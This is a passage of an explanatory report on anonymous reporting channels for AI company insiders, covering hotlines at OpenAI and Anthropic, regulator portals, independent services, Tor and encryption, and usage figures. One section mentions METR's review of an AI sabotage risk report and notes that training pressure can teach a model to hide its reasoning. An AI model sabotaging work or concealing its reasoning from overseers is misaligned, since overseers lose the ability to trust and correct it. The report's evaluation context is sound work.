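# Why AI company insiders rarely use anonymous reporting tools, and what would make them trust one

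## What anonymous reporting tools can AI company insiders use?

An anonymous reporting tool is a hotline, web form or message box through which a person can report danger or wrongdoing at work without giving a name. Banks, hospitals and government departments have run such tools for decades, but they are newer in AI. There they matter most at the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These companies test their own systems and keep many of the results private. Insiders, meaning current and former employees, contractors and board members with non-public knowledge of a company, are therefore best placed to know if it skipped or misdescribed a safety test.

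A channel is a route that an organisation sets up to receive reports, and the operator is whoever runs it and reads what arrives. For AI insiders, the operator may be the company itself, a public authority, or an independent body such as a charity or a newspaper.

Much of the current discussion began on 4 June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the named signatories, had risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

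The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. They also asked each company to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI, explained that this last request concerns confidential information.

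The letter's signatories also accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, insiders should try it before going to the public. Until then, they wanted insiders to stay free to go to the public.

### How an anonymous report works

The operator of a reporting tool does not know who sent an anonymous report, but does know who sent a confidential one and promises not to reveal the name. People often confuse the two. In September 2026, according to the local news story *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the state attorney general invited AI workers to report "confidentially" through a portal that also takes anonymous complaints. The difference matters greatly to the person reporting, because a careless employee, a hacker or a court order can expose a name the operator promised to protect. An operator who never learned the name cannot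 reveal it, though someone may still be able to work it out from the report.

Suppose an engineer finds that a company released a model without a test that its own safety rules require. The engineer opens a web form, preferably at home on a personal device, describes what happened and when, attaches a document or two, and leaves the name field empty. The tool then displays an access code, which the engineer writes down because it is now the only link between them and the report.

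The code opens a two-way inbox, where the operator and the anonymous reporter can write to each other. A few days later, the operator asks which version of the model was involved and who approved the release. The engineer logs in with the code and decides whether to answer. This exchange often determines whether the report is useful. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. It may ask an anonymous reporter for more information, or even a meeting, but the reporter can choose whether to agree.

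If the operator has no email address for a reporter, it cannot alert them that a question is waiting in the inbox. For this reason, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, asks people who submit a question to its *Third Opinion* service to log in every day or two.

### What Tor and encryption hide

Two technologies come up again and again in operators' promises, and they protect against different people.

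Tor is free software that passes a connection through several volunteer-run computers in turn, so that no single one has a record of both where the connection started and where it ends. An employer watching the office network cannot see which site a Tor user is visiting, and the site does not receive the visitor's network address. The employer can usually see that somebody is using Tor, which may raise questions in a small office. Tor also does not stop monitoring software on a work laptop from recording the screen. *New York Poised to Become One of Most Whistleblower-Friendly Places*, a blog post on the New York portal by the law firm Constantine Cannon, therefore overstates Tor's protection when it describes it as a browser that "prevents surveillance".

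End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the intended recipient can read it, not internet providers or anyone who intercepts it. It still leaves much of the message's metadata exposed, such as its time, the device and the network address.

The web address of OpenAI's hotline is on the domain of EQS Group, which sells reporting software to companies. EQS Group's product page *Security* states that encryption prevents its own staff from reading customers' reports and that the system uses no tracking. *Features* adds that nobody outside the customer company can access the data. Encryption therefore protects someone who uses the hotline from EQS and eavesdroppers, but not from OpenAI, whose staff have to read the reports. Staying anonymous to OpenAI depends on the absence of metadata and on how carefully the person writes, because neither Tor nor encryption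 can disguise a fact that only a few people knew.

### Company hotlines

OpenAI opened its Integrity Line in April 2024, two months before the open letter. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a 24-hour service for employees who would rather not go to a manager, human resources or the legal department. It takes spoken and written reports and has a two-way inbox. OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, agents and anyone else providing services to the company. It asks contract staff to go to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees.

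The hotline accepts more than reports of lawbreaking, which addresses one of the signatories' complaints. OpenAI's policy defines an "AI safety concern" as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include gaps in testing before a launch and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. But the hotline also takes reports of misconduct, and OpenAI's list of misconduct includes leaks to the media, so an insider who goes to a journalist instead could be reported by colleagues through the same hotline.

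OpenAI says of anonymous reports that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". This is a stronger commitment than a promise not to look, but it is still the company's own claim about its system.

Anthropic's anonymous channel is narrower. According to the company's Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, employees can use it to report possible violations of the company's commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. They can also raise safety concerns through an emergency alert system and a general forum for suggestions. The anonymous channel runs on software from NAVEX, another vendor of corporate hotlines, according to a summary by AIWI. Anthropic wrote the channel's policy for employees and board members, though AIWI reads it as also covering research partners and outside organisations that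 test models. Other kinds of misconduct fall under separate policies, which Anthropic had not published when AIWI wrote its summary.

Less information is available about the remaining companies. The most useful source is the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a set of multiple-choice answers that companies gave about themselves to a nonprofit that grades them on safety. All four companies that completed the questions said they allow anonymous reports. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the strongest option available, which was technical protection for anonymous reporters plus a confidentiality commitment to named ones. Google DeepMind claimed technical protection, while xAI specified no technical measures. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, preferred not to answer.

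The companies differed more over what a person may report. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ticked every kind of concern on the list. OpenAI ticked all except misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public. xAI ticked only violations of law, which would leave out most of what worried the 2024 signatories. Outsiders can check few of these answers against a published policy. When OpenAI released its revised policy in January 2026, AIWI noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish theirs. Google DeepMind had pointed the Future of Life Institute to Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies.

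### Regulators' portals

An insider who does not want the company to read the report can go to a public authority. The European Union has the only one of these channels that a regulator built specifically for AI. Its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, opened the tool in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, anyone with a professional connection to such a company may submit a report in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow progress and answer questions while staying anonymous. The report must concern a harmful practice or another violation of the AI Act, so the tool is a poor fit for dangers the Act does not cover.

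In California, home to several of the largest developers, employees can report to the state attorney general. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects those who report catastrophic risks from a frontier model. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a summary for lawyers, lists inadequate security, loss of control and help with dangerous weapons among the risks covered, and names the attorney general, federal authorities and internal channels as recipients. The federal option is vague because no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

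The California act's protection of identity is closer to confidentiality than to anonymity. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, the act exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist or company lawyer cannot obtain a report with a records request. The exemption does not limit what the attorney general's staff can see.

*New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 17 September 2026) reported that the state was now actively soliciting complaints from AI company employees. Attorney General Letitia James directed them to a portal that appears to be the one her office opened on 2 October 2019 for whistleblowers of every kind. At that launch, the office called itself the first US government agency to let whistleblowers send documents and exchange messages without a traceable identity (Orrick, *New York launches online whistleblower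 submission system*, 2019). Users have to download Tor, and each receives a unique code for later messages (Lowenstein Sandler, *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*).

The 2026 alert kept the same reporting tool but widened the invitation to any worker with relevant inside knowledge, without naming a company. The office seeks reports of conduct in AI product development that may break state or federal law, including laws on data security, hacking, privacy and fraud. From 1 January 2027, those laws will include the state's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly.

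### Independent services and newsrooms

Many insiders have seen something that looks wrong but are not yet sure they have anything to report. They would like to ask an expert, but describing what they saw could break a confidentiality agreement. AIWI built Third Opinion for this situation. Insiders can use it to get answers to their questions, but not to make disclosures.

AIWI gives the example of an invented employee, Tom, whose company does not publish its evaluations, the tests it runs on its models. Tom suspects that this is inadequate for a company of its size but wonders whether he is overreacting. He uses Tor on his own computer to ask, through AIWI's form, whether his company should publish them. The form runs on AIWI's own servers in Germany and uses GlobaLeaks, open-source software that newsrooms and charities use for the same purpose. Tom writes down his login details and comes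 back two days later.

AIWI then offers a call over anonymous software, with the camera off and no real names. Together they reword the question so that an outsider can answer it without knowing the company. It now asks what should determine whether a lab publishes its evaluations, and what leading labs have done in public. Tom suggests two researchers and AIWI adds a third. AIWI recruits experts separately for each question, and they see it only after accepting confidentiality terms. Their answers arrive in the inbox over about three weeks, and Tom can send follow-up questions there. He can stop at that point, but if he is still worried, AIWI will help him find specialised lawyers and the money to pay them. He can share confidential details with these lawyers under legal privilege. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

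The main protection here is that the sensitive facts never enter the system. AIWI tells users to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could guess who sent it. It also advises them to avoid work devices, use a public network they do not normally visit, and have a language model on their own computer rewrite the text to remove their personal style. It acknowledges that complete security is impossible and that many of the weak points are on the user's side. This caution also limits users to general answers. Experts who know nothing about the company can tell Tom what good practice looks like, but not whether his employer has broken its word.

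Other independent channels do take the facts themselves. Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers, offers an encrypted digital safe for information that a person is not ready to release. This is a form of information escrow, in which a service holds a report until a preset condition is met. Newsrooms often use SecureDrop, open-source software that the Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains. It works over Tor and gives each source a codename they can use to return to the inbox. Anyone may write to a newsroom about anything, and the journalists decide what to publish.

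| Channel | Who may use it | What it accepts | What the operator promises about identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Integrity Line | Employees, interns, contractors and other service providers | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | No access to metadata; anonymous follow-up |
| Anthropic: anonymous channel | Employees and board members; apparently some outside partners | Possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Anonymous reporting, with confidentiality protections |
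| European Commission: AI Act tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Violations of the AI Act | Anonymous inbox; internal procedures to protect identity |
| California Attorney General | Employees of AI developers, with limits on who qualifies for protection | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Exemption from public records requests |
| New York Attorney General | Anyone with relevant inside knowledge | Possible violations of state or federal law | Anonymous submission over Tor; unique code |
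| AIWI: Third Opinion | People working on frontier AI | Questions without confidential content | Tor only; deletion after 21 days of inactivity |
| Psst | Technology workers | Information to store or share | Encrypted storage |
| SecureDrop | Anyone | Documents and messages for a newsroom | Tor; codename in place of a name |

### How much of the 2024 request exists

Anonymous internal reporting channels are now common among the leading AI developers, and SB 53 requires the large ones to have one. These channels serve former employees less well. OpenAI's definition of its personnel does not mention former employees, and its policy expressly protects them only where EU law requires it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that former employees have fewer channels because, for example, they no longer have a human resources contact.

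OpenAI staff cannot send anonymous reports directly to the board, because the compliance team reads them first and decides which ones go higher. Staff can reach regulators through government portals. OpenAI tells them that they may contact outside authorities without notifying the company, and it names the California hotline, but the authorities it lists are all government bodies. Independent organisations of the kind the signatories wanted, such as AIWI, already exist, but no company process directs staff to them.

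The gap is widest in what insiders can verify. An insider at OpenAI has no evident way to confirm that the Integrity Line keeps no metadata. Insiders who use the New York portal or Third Opinion depend less on the operator's word, because Tor conceals their network address before the message arrives. Anyone can also inspect the published code of GlobaLeaks or SecureDrop, but outsiders can't confirm that a particular server is running that code unaltered.

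The letter's signatories agreed to try an anonymous process first only once an adequate one existed. OpenAI still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. The two sides have not agreed on how to judge when a process is good enough that insiders should try it first.

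## How much are the tools used, and what do insiders do instead?

Nobody outside the companies knows how often AI insiders use these tools. The belief that they rarely do is based mostly on what becomes public, which leaves out reports that lead to quiet corrections inside a company.

### Published counts

As of December 2025, no AI company had published regular figures on how many reports its channel received or what came of them, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI wants companies to release the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the rate of retaliation, meaning any harm to a person's job, pay or standing because they reported. Anthropic's policy commits the company to monitoring the channel and having it reviewed, but not to publishing figures. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that AIWI's founder,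 Karl Koch, was keen to see whether the policy included a commitment to publish.

The outside organizations that grade AI companies have not asked how many reports the companies receive either. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) has sixteen questions on whistleblowing, which cover who may report, how quickly the company must reply and which forms of retaliation its policy forbids, but not the number of reports. A company could therefore give the best answer to every question even if its hotline had never received a message.

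The closest thing to a usage figure from a frontier AI company is Anthropic's statement that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy "related to sabotage risks or mitigations". Anthropic told this to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR was reviewing a 2025 report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 model posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR had asked whether any whistleblowing had occurred concerning that report or the documents behind it.

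That answer is narrower than the question because it leaves out reports on other subjects, such as tests for biological weapons. The company also could not have counted a complaint that an employee took to a regulator without telling anyone else. The answer also comes from the company itself. METR tried to check a separate set of Anthropic's answers by interviewing staff. It had spoken to only one employee by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

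One of those other answers did change. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. So a reporting line can receive no reports even when the record contains an error, because nobody has noticed the error yet.

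Few usage figures are available for the public and independent channels either. The European Commission had published no statistics on its AI Act tool by early 2026, according to an article by AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications and is not an ideal source. The same article reports that the Commission's whistleblower tool for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, received 20 submissions in 2024. If that is right and the AI tool attracts similar interest, it would receive a few dozen submissions a year at most from the whole industry. AIWI advertises Third Opinion beside its case studies without saying how many people have used it. No count is readily available for Psst.

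### Sixteen stories in the press

Public disclosures are easier to count. AIWI searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. By March 2026 it had published 22 of them, six from named whistleblowers and sixteen from anonymous ones. AIWI says all sixteen anonymous cases, which date from March 2025 to February 2026, reached the public through journalists.

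Seven entries in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. (AIWI's summary gives six for OpenAI and five for xAI, which does not match its list.) Some look like the kind of concern that company hotlines exist to receive. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and had run tests on earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI's Integrity Line, which now expressly takes reports of such gaps in testing, had been open for a year by then. AIWI's entry does not record whether any of the eight had tried the hotline.

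Other cases show why a person might go straight to a reporter. In August 2025, Reuters revealed a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversation. Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had approved it. An employee who objected internally would have been asking the company to investigate a decision it had made through its proper procedures.

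In at least one case, staff raised concerns internally, though not anonymously, before those concerns reached the press. More than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI told the *Washington Post* in February 2026 that safety teams had "repeatedly warned management" that the company's tools could produce sexual images of children.

The sixteen cases can't support AIWI's conclusion that anonymous reporting is "now far outpacing public disclosure". Anonymous cases were much easier to add because they are short summaries of news stories with unnamed sources, while the six named cases are longer studies that AIWI selected from many and sent to the whistleblowers for comment. The number of entries also doesn't show how many people came forward, since one entry may represent a single source and another more than thirty xAI workers.

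Some of the sources were also not AI company insiders. The entry on xAI's contract with the Pentagon relies on a former Pentagon contracting official and unnamed defence analysts. The entry on the use of xAI's Grok model to monitor federal workers relies on federal employees and other people who knew about the government programme. These people were unlikely to use a company hotline. Several more entries cover matters that a safety channel would probably reject, such as slow progress on OpenAI's Stargate data centres or the departure of half of xAI's founders.

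The larger difficulty is that AIWI built the collection from public material. It would have published the same list whether OpenAI's hotline had received no anonymous safety reports over the same twelve months or had received 200 and dealt properly with every one. The list would also omit an anonymous report to the EU's AI Office or the California attorney general unless the authority acted on it in public. The method therefore nearly guaranteed that all sixteen cases would be ones that went through journalists, so the result cannot show that insiders prefer journalists to hotlines.

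AIWI goes further and states that in each case internal channels for the concern were missing, inadequate, or part of the problem. That may be true, but AIWI did not ask the companies about the cases, and few of its entries describe what the sources had tried beforehand.

AIWI classes four of the six named cases as ones where the person raised concerns internally first and externally later. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking within Google for explanations about a censored search engine for China before he resigned. Shane Jones raised his worries about Microsoft's image generator with the company before he took them to a US regulator and the Senate. Timnit Gebru at Google and Lukasz Krupski at Tesla also raised their concerns internally first. The exceptions are Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal documents, and Daniel Kokotajlo with the other signatories of the 2024 open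 letter.

### What whistleblowers did in other industries

Because there are so few AI cases to study, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines older cases from other industries. Beri and Baker drew a random sample of 30 from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, a Washington nonprofit. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news articles and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motive. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, of which intelligence and energy are the most common. Nearly three quarters happened in the United States.

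Half of the 30 people first reported inside the organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Earlier research by Vandekerckhove and Phillips found the same shift, which is some evidence that it also happens in less famous cases.

Only four people, or 13%, sought anonymity, and none of their cases is an example of a hotline working. Thomas Tamm spoke to the *New York Times*, Chelsea Manning sent files to WikiLeaks, Reality Winner leaked to *The Intercept*, and the source of the Panama Papers went to journalists and has never come forward. Manning and Winner later lost their anonymity.

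Beri and Baker found that 17 of the 30 people in their sample suffered retaliation and could not determine whether three others did, so the rate was between 57% and 67%. Harassment was the most common form, and between 20% and 30% of the sample lost their jobs unjustly. Before reporting, at least 43% feared retaliation and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. Beri and Baker could determine whether people had this doubt for only 17 of the 30, and 12 of those 17 did.

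Both lists include only people who reported despite their doubts, not those who had the same doubts and kept quiet. Beri and Baker acknowledge that this makes it hard to say how people who report differ from those who don't. They also warn that their sample favours famous cases, and a person who stays anonymous makes a poorer news story. They attribute the 13% mainly to this bias and partly to stress, which they think impaired some people's decisions. The retaliation figure is probably biased in the same way, though they don't emphasise this, because an employee whose manager listens and fixes the fault has no reason to end up on a list of notable whistleblowers.

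Figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays for tips about financial wrongdoing, depend less on famous cases. According to AIWI, 75% of the SEC's successful cases in 2021 came from people who had gone to their employer first. AIWI expects the proportion in AI to be at least as high, because regulators know so little about what happens inside the companies. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it. People who go to their employer also usually speak to a manager, and a hotline wouldn't record those conversations.

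### How often employees elsewhere use a hotline

NAVEX, the vendor whose software Anthropic uses, publishes yearly figures from its customers. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees, which together received 2.37 million reports in 2025. Retail, health care and finance head its list of industries. It has no separate figures for AI companies.

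The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest rate NAVEX has recorded, and the median share of reports made anonymously was 55%. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would receive about 83 reports a year. Roughly 45 of them would be anonymous, although multiplying two medians gives only a rough estimate.

The result depends on what a company counts. The median is 2.36 among organisations that log every concern, including those raised in conversation or by email, and 1.06 among those that log only web forms and telephone hotlines. The second method is closer to what most people mean by a reporting tool, and it implies 53 reports a year for the company of 5,000. Half of the organisations that count this way fall between 0.5 and 2.5, or 25 to 125 reports for a company of that size. NAVEX also gives medians of 1.86 for North America and 0.77 for Europe, so the same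 company might expect 93 reports if it were in San Francisco and 39 if it were in Paris.

People choose anonymity mostly when the tool makes it easy. At the median organisation, 71% of web reports and 50% of telephone reports are anonymous, but only 3% of those that arrive by other means. After filing, 31% of anonymous reporters came back to the system at least once, and the rest never saw any questions the operator left in the inbox.

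The NAVEX benchmark leaves out any organisation that received fewer than ten reports in the year. An AI company whose hotline nobody used would therefore not appear in the data, and the medians describe hotlines that already work to some extent.

Most reports also have little to do with danger to the public. Workplace conduct, such as harassment, discrimination and rudeness, makes up 47.8% of all reports. Another 34.5% fall under business integrity, a broad category that includes conflicts of interest, data privacy and the quality of patient care. The closest match to an AI safety concern in that category is "product quality and safety", at 0.69% of all reports.

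For the company of 5,000, that comes to 0.57 reports a year, or about one every 21 months. NAVEX also calculates the share for each organisation and takes the median. That median is 1.85%, which would mean about three reports every two years. Only 18% of reports about product problems were anonymous. On these figures, the company could expect one anonymous report about product safety every four to ten years.

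An AI company should probably expect more reports than this, because its product is the main source of the danger and many of its staff joined out of concern about that danger. A general hotline at a company of this size would normally receive dozens of reports a year. But a channel that accepts only reports of safety policy breaches could go a whole year without an anonymous report and still be in line with other industries.

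### Whether more reports are a bad sign

A company that publishes its figures may fear that a high number of reports will look like evidence of wrongdoing. NAVEX Global (2018) learned from talks with compliance officers that many leadership teams had a goal of zero reports. It pointed out that this goal is easy to reach if employees do not know about the system or do not feel comfortable using it. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has an interest in this argument, but independent academics have tested the argument on NAVEX's data.

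Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. They compared how companies with heavily used reporting systems and companies with little-used ones fared in court. If more reports simply meant more misconduct, the companies with heavily used systems should have faced more lawsuits.

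Companies whose internal reporting systems were used more faced fewer lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) is the two professors' summary of an earlier version of their paper. In that version, an increase in use of one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a company and the average, went with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. The published paper found a similar pattern for government fines. Heavier use did not go with more reports to regulators, which should reassure managers who worry that encouraging complaints will send people outside.

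Stubben and Welch think that the reports gave managers a chance to deal with problems before they grew. The data fit that account but do not prove it. Companies that used their systems heavily also tended to be older and more profitable, and those with weaker governance used them less, so good management could explain both the heavy use and the fewer lawsuits. Harassment claims and accounting disputes are also very different from the risks that worry AI insiders, few of which have ever come before a court. The warning about low numbers still applies, because a lack of reports at these companies was not a sign of a clean record.

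### What a count of zero can mean

Anthropic's answer to METR may mean that there was nothing to report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the model was low, and the subject was narrow enough that a year without reports would not be surprising. The NAVEX figures allow a rough check. If reports about product safety arrive independently at an average of 0.57 a year, the chance of a year with none is e^−0.57, or about 57%. For anonymous reports alone, at 0.1 a year, it is about 90%. Even at the higher estimate of 1.5 reports a year, named and anonymous together, roughly one year in five would have no reports.

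Low use may also mean that people settled their concerns in the open. An engineer who suspects that someone skipped a required test can ask about it in the team's chat. If a colleague finds the missing results or runs the test that afternoon, nobody has reason to file an anonymous report. A company where this happens often would have few or no hotline reports because its safety culture is excellent.

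A lack of reports may also mean that somebody saw a breach but did not trust the hotline. The public record offers little evidence of this at Anthropic. Only one of AIWI's sixteen stories concerns the company, and it is about a dispute with the Pentagon over military use. But an insider who distrusts the hotline may also distrust journalists, especially after another of the sixteen stories revealed that OpenAI had used a custom version of ChatGPT to look for the source of leaks. The hotline could also be empty because people have never heard of it.

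A count of reports alone can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't show how many people had a concern. An independent survey could find out by asking staff whether they had seen a possible breach of the safety rules in the past year, whom they told, and what happened next. Someone outside the company should run it, since anyone who distrusts the hotline is unlikely to be candid in a questionnaire from the department that runs it. Other records would help to confirm the result.

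| Evidence | If there was nothing to report | If people settled concerns openly | If people distrusted the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent staff survey | Very few saw a possible breach | Some did, and most told a manager or colleague | Some did, and many told nobody or told outsiders |
| Concerns in emails, meetings and chat | Few | Many, with an answer on record | Few, or many without an answer |
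| Reports to the same operator on other subjects | Normal for the company's size | Normal or a little low | Low |
| Breaches that auditors or journalists find later | Rare | Rare, and already familiar inside the company | More frequent, with no earlier report |

The easiest comparison is with reports on other subjects, because a company with a general hotline already has the data. If 5,000 employees send 50 reports a year about pay and harassment but none about safety, they evidently know about the hotline and are willing to use it for some things. If they send only two reports in total, the company can conclude very little from the lack of safety reports. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, so it would have to combine records from several channels.

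Companies could also check whether concerns that reached the press had first been reported through their hotlines. For example, OpenAI's compliance team could look for any report about the shortened safety tests from before the *Financial Times* wrote about them in April 2025. An earlier report would mean that somebody used the hotline and the story still reached the press. If nobody had filed one, the newspaper's eight sources either raised the issue elsewhere in the company or went straight to a journalist, and only they could say which.

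## Do insiders know a tool exists, and can they use it under pressure?

Insiders may not use a hotline because they don't know about it or because they don't trust it. A company can largely fix the first problem by telling everyone where the form is and what it is for, but a reminder does little for people who think the company will punish them.

Both problems seem to exist at frontier AI companies, though the evidence is thin. When AIWI began campaigning in July 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, it cited interviews with current and former insiders and reported that many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One insider was poorly informed about the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them directly.

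AIWI did not say how many people it interviewed or how many it meant by "many". Critics were probably overrepresented, since AIWI also reported that every insider it had spoken to supported its campaign. The same conversations gave AIWI a reasonable impression of at least one company's system. In December 2025 AIWI wrote that many employees do not learn that their company's system exists "until it is too late", again without a figure.

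The insider's discomfort about asking is understandable, because an employee who asks human resources how to report a safety breach reveals that they may have one to report. Employees can therefore get this information safely only if the company sends it to everyone without being asked.

### A survey with no results yet

AIWI has since tried to collect firmer evidence through a survey it developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey opened in 2026 to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension. The questions cover awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them. AIWI promises a report, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026.

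Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, and AIWI does not plan to compare companies. So the results may never show whether Anthropic's staff know their hotline better than xAI's staff know theirs.

An anonymous survey also has to keep out impostors. AIWI recruits through routes that give it some idea of who is answering, asks trivial questions that only insiders could get right, and removes answers that contradict each other. These checks help establish that respondents work at the companies, but the respondents may still not be typical employees. People who hear about the survey through AIWI's contacts probably know more about whistleblowing than their colleagues do, so the results could overstate awareness. People with a grievance have more reason to take part, which could overstate distrust, while the most frightened employees may not even open the survey.

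Even AIWI's instructions contain mistakes that could worry or expose a careful insider. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" near the top of the page, but further down it says that, to catch fake responses, it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. For people who would rather book an interview under an email alias, it suggests adding "+survey" to a Gmail username. The recipient can still read the rest of the address, which reveals the person's name if they use it as their username. Apple's Hide My Email, which AIWI also suggests, avoids this problem by creating a random address.

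### One employee's search for the form

In 2024, an Anthropic employee described in a public online discussion how they would anonymously report a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. They remembered that a reporting line existed and guessed that an internal short link led to it, but they couldn't recall whether the link's name had to do with "reports" or "violations". They searched the links that began with "rsp-" and found "rsp-noncompliance".

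The link opened a two-page policy on who could report what. The policy linked to the outside reporting platform, which worked from any device, so someone could use it at home or after leaving the company.

This was a good result for Anthropic, but the conditions were easy. The employee knew the company's safety rules well, was under no strain, and was comfortable discussing the hotline with strangers. They added that in practice they would post a concern in a suitable Slack channel, confident that colleagues would welcome it. A contractor in their second week might not know that breaches of this policy have their own reporting line, and searching for it on a work laptop could leave a record.

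The employee immediately fixed part of the problem by adding alternative names for the link. Anthropic made a larger improvement in December 2025 by publishing the policy. Staff can now read it on a private phone without using the company's network, and so can former staff who no longer have access to internal links.

### From a worry to a sent report

Finding the form is one of several steps in using an anonymous channel. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic suspects that the company released a model without testing how much it could help with cyberattacks. The engineer must first work out whether the channel accepts this kind of concern.

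That channel is for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but since December 2025 Anthropic has also used a second set of rules, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. That framework covers cyberattacks. The thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

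The engineer therefore has to know which document required the missing test. AIWI, whose staff read such policies professionally, found the relation between the channel's policy and Anthropic's other policies "a bit confusing". An engineer who gives up may say nothing, or may raise the matter in the company's general forum for safety suggestions, which Anthropic does not describe as anonymous. If the engineer posted there under their own name and an anonymous report about the same test arrived a week later, colleagues would remember who had asked about it. OpenAI defines a safety concern more broadly and uses one hotline for both safety and misconduct, so its staff mostly don't have to work out which policy applies.

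AIWI advises insiders to get legal advice before they raise anything internally, because it can determine which protections they have later. Few people would think of calling a lawyer before asking a question at work, but Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that most people who approached the service wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* reports that Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including submissions from 55 people to a trial version of its digital safe. Psst serves technology and government workers in general, so the number from AI companies is probably much smaller.

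The engineer then has to switch from the work laptop to a personal device. When GIJN tried out Psst's safe, it saw constant reminders never to use an employer-provided device. Such warnings help someone who is about to type a report, but they come too late for someone who found the site through a search at the office, because the employer's network may already have logged the visit. Roth, Güldenring and colleagues (2013) warned in *A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* that merely opening a whistleblowing site or using Tor might be incriminating enough to set off an investigation. AIWI's survey page has a QR code that lets a visitor move from a work screen to a private phone, but switching doesn't erase any record of the first visit.

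### Installing software that hides the sender

The hotlines at OpenAI and Anthropic open in an ordinary browser. The New York attorney general's portal, Third Opinion and SecureDrop all require Tor, which most people reach through a program called Tor Browser. Researchers have tested how well newcomers can use it, though none of the studies below involved AI company staff.

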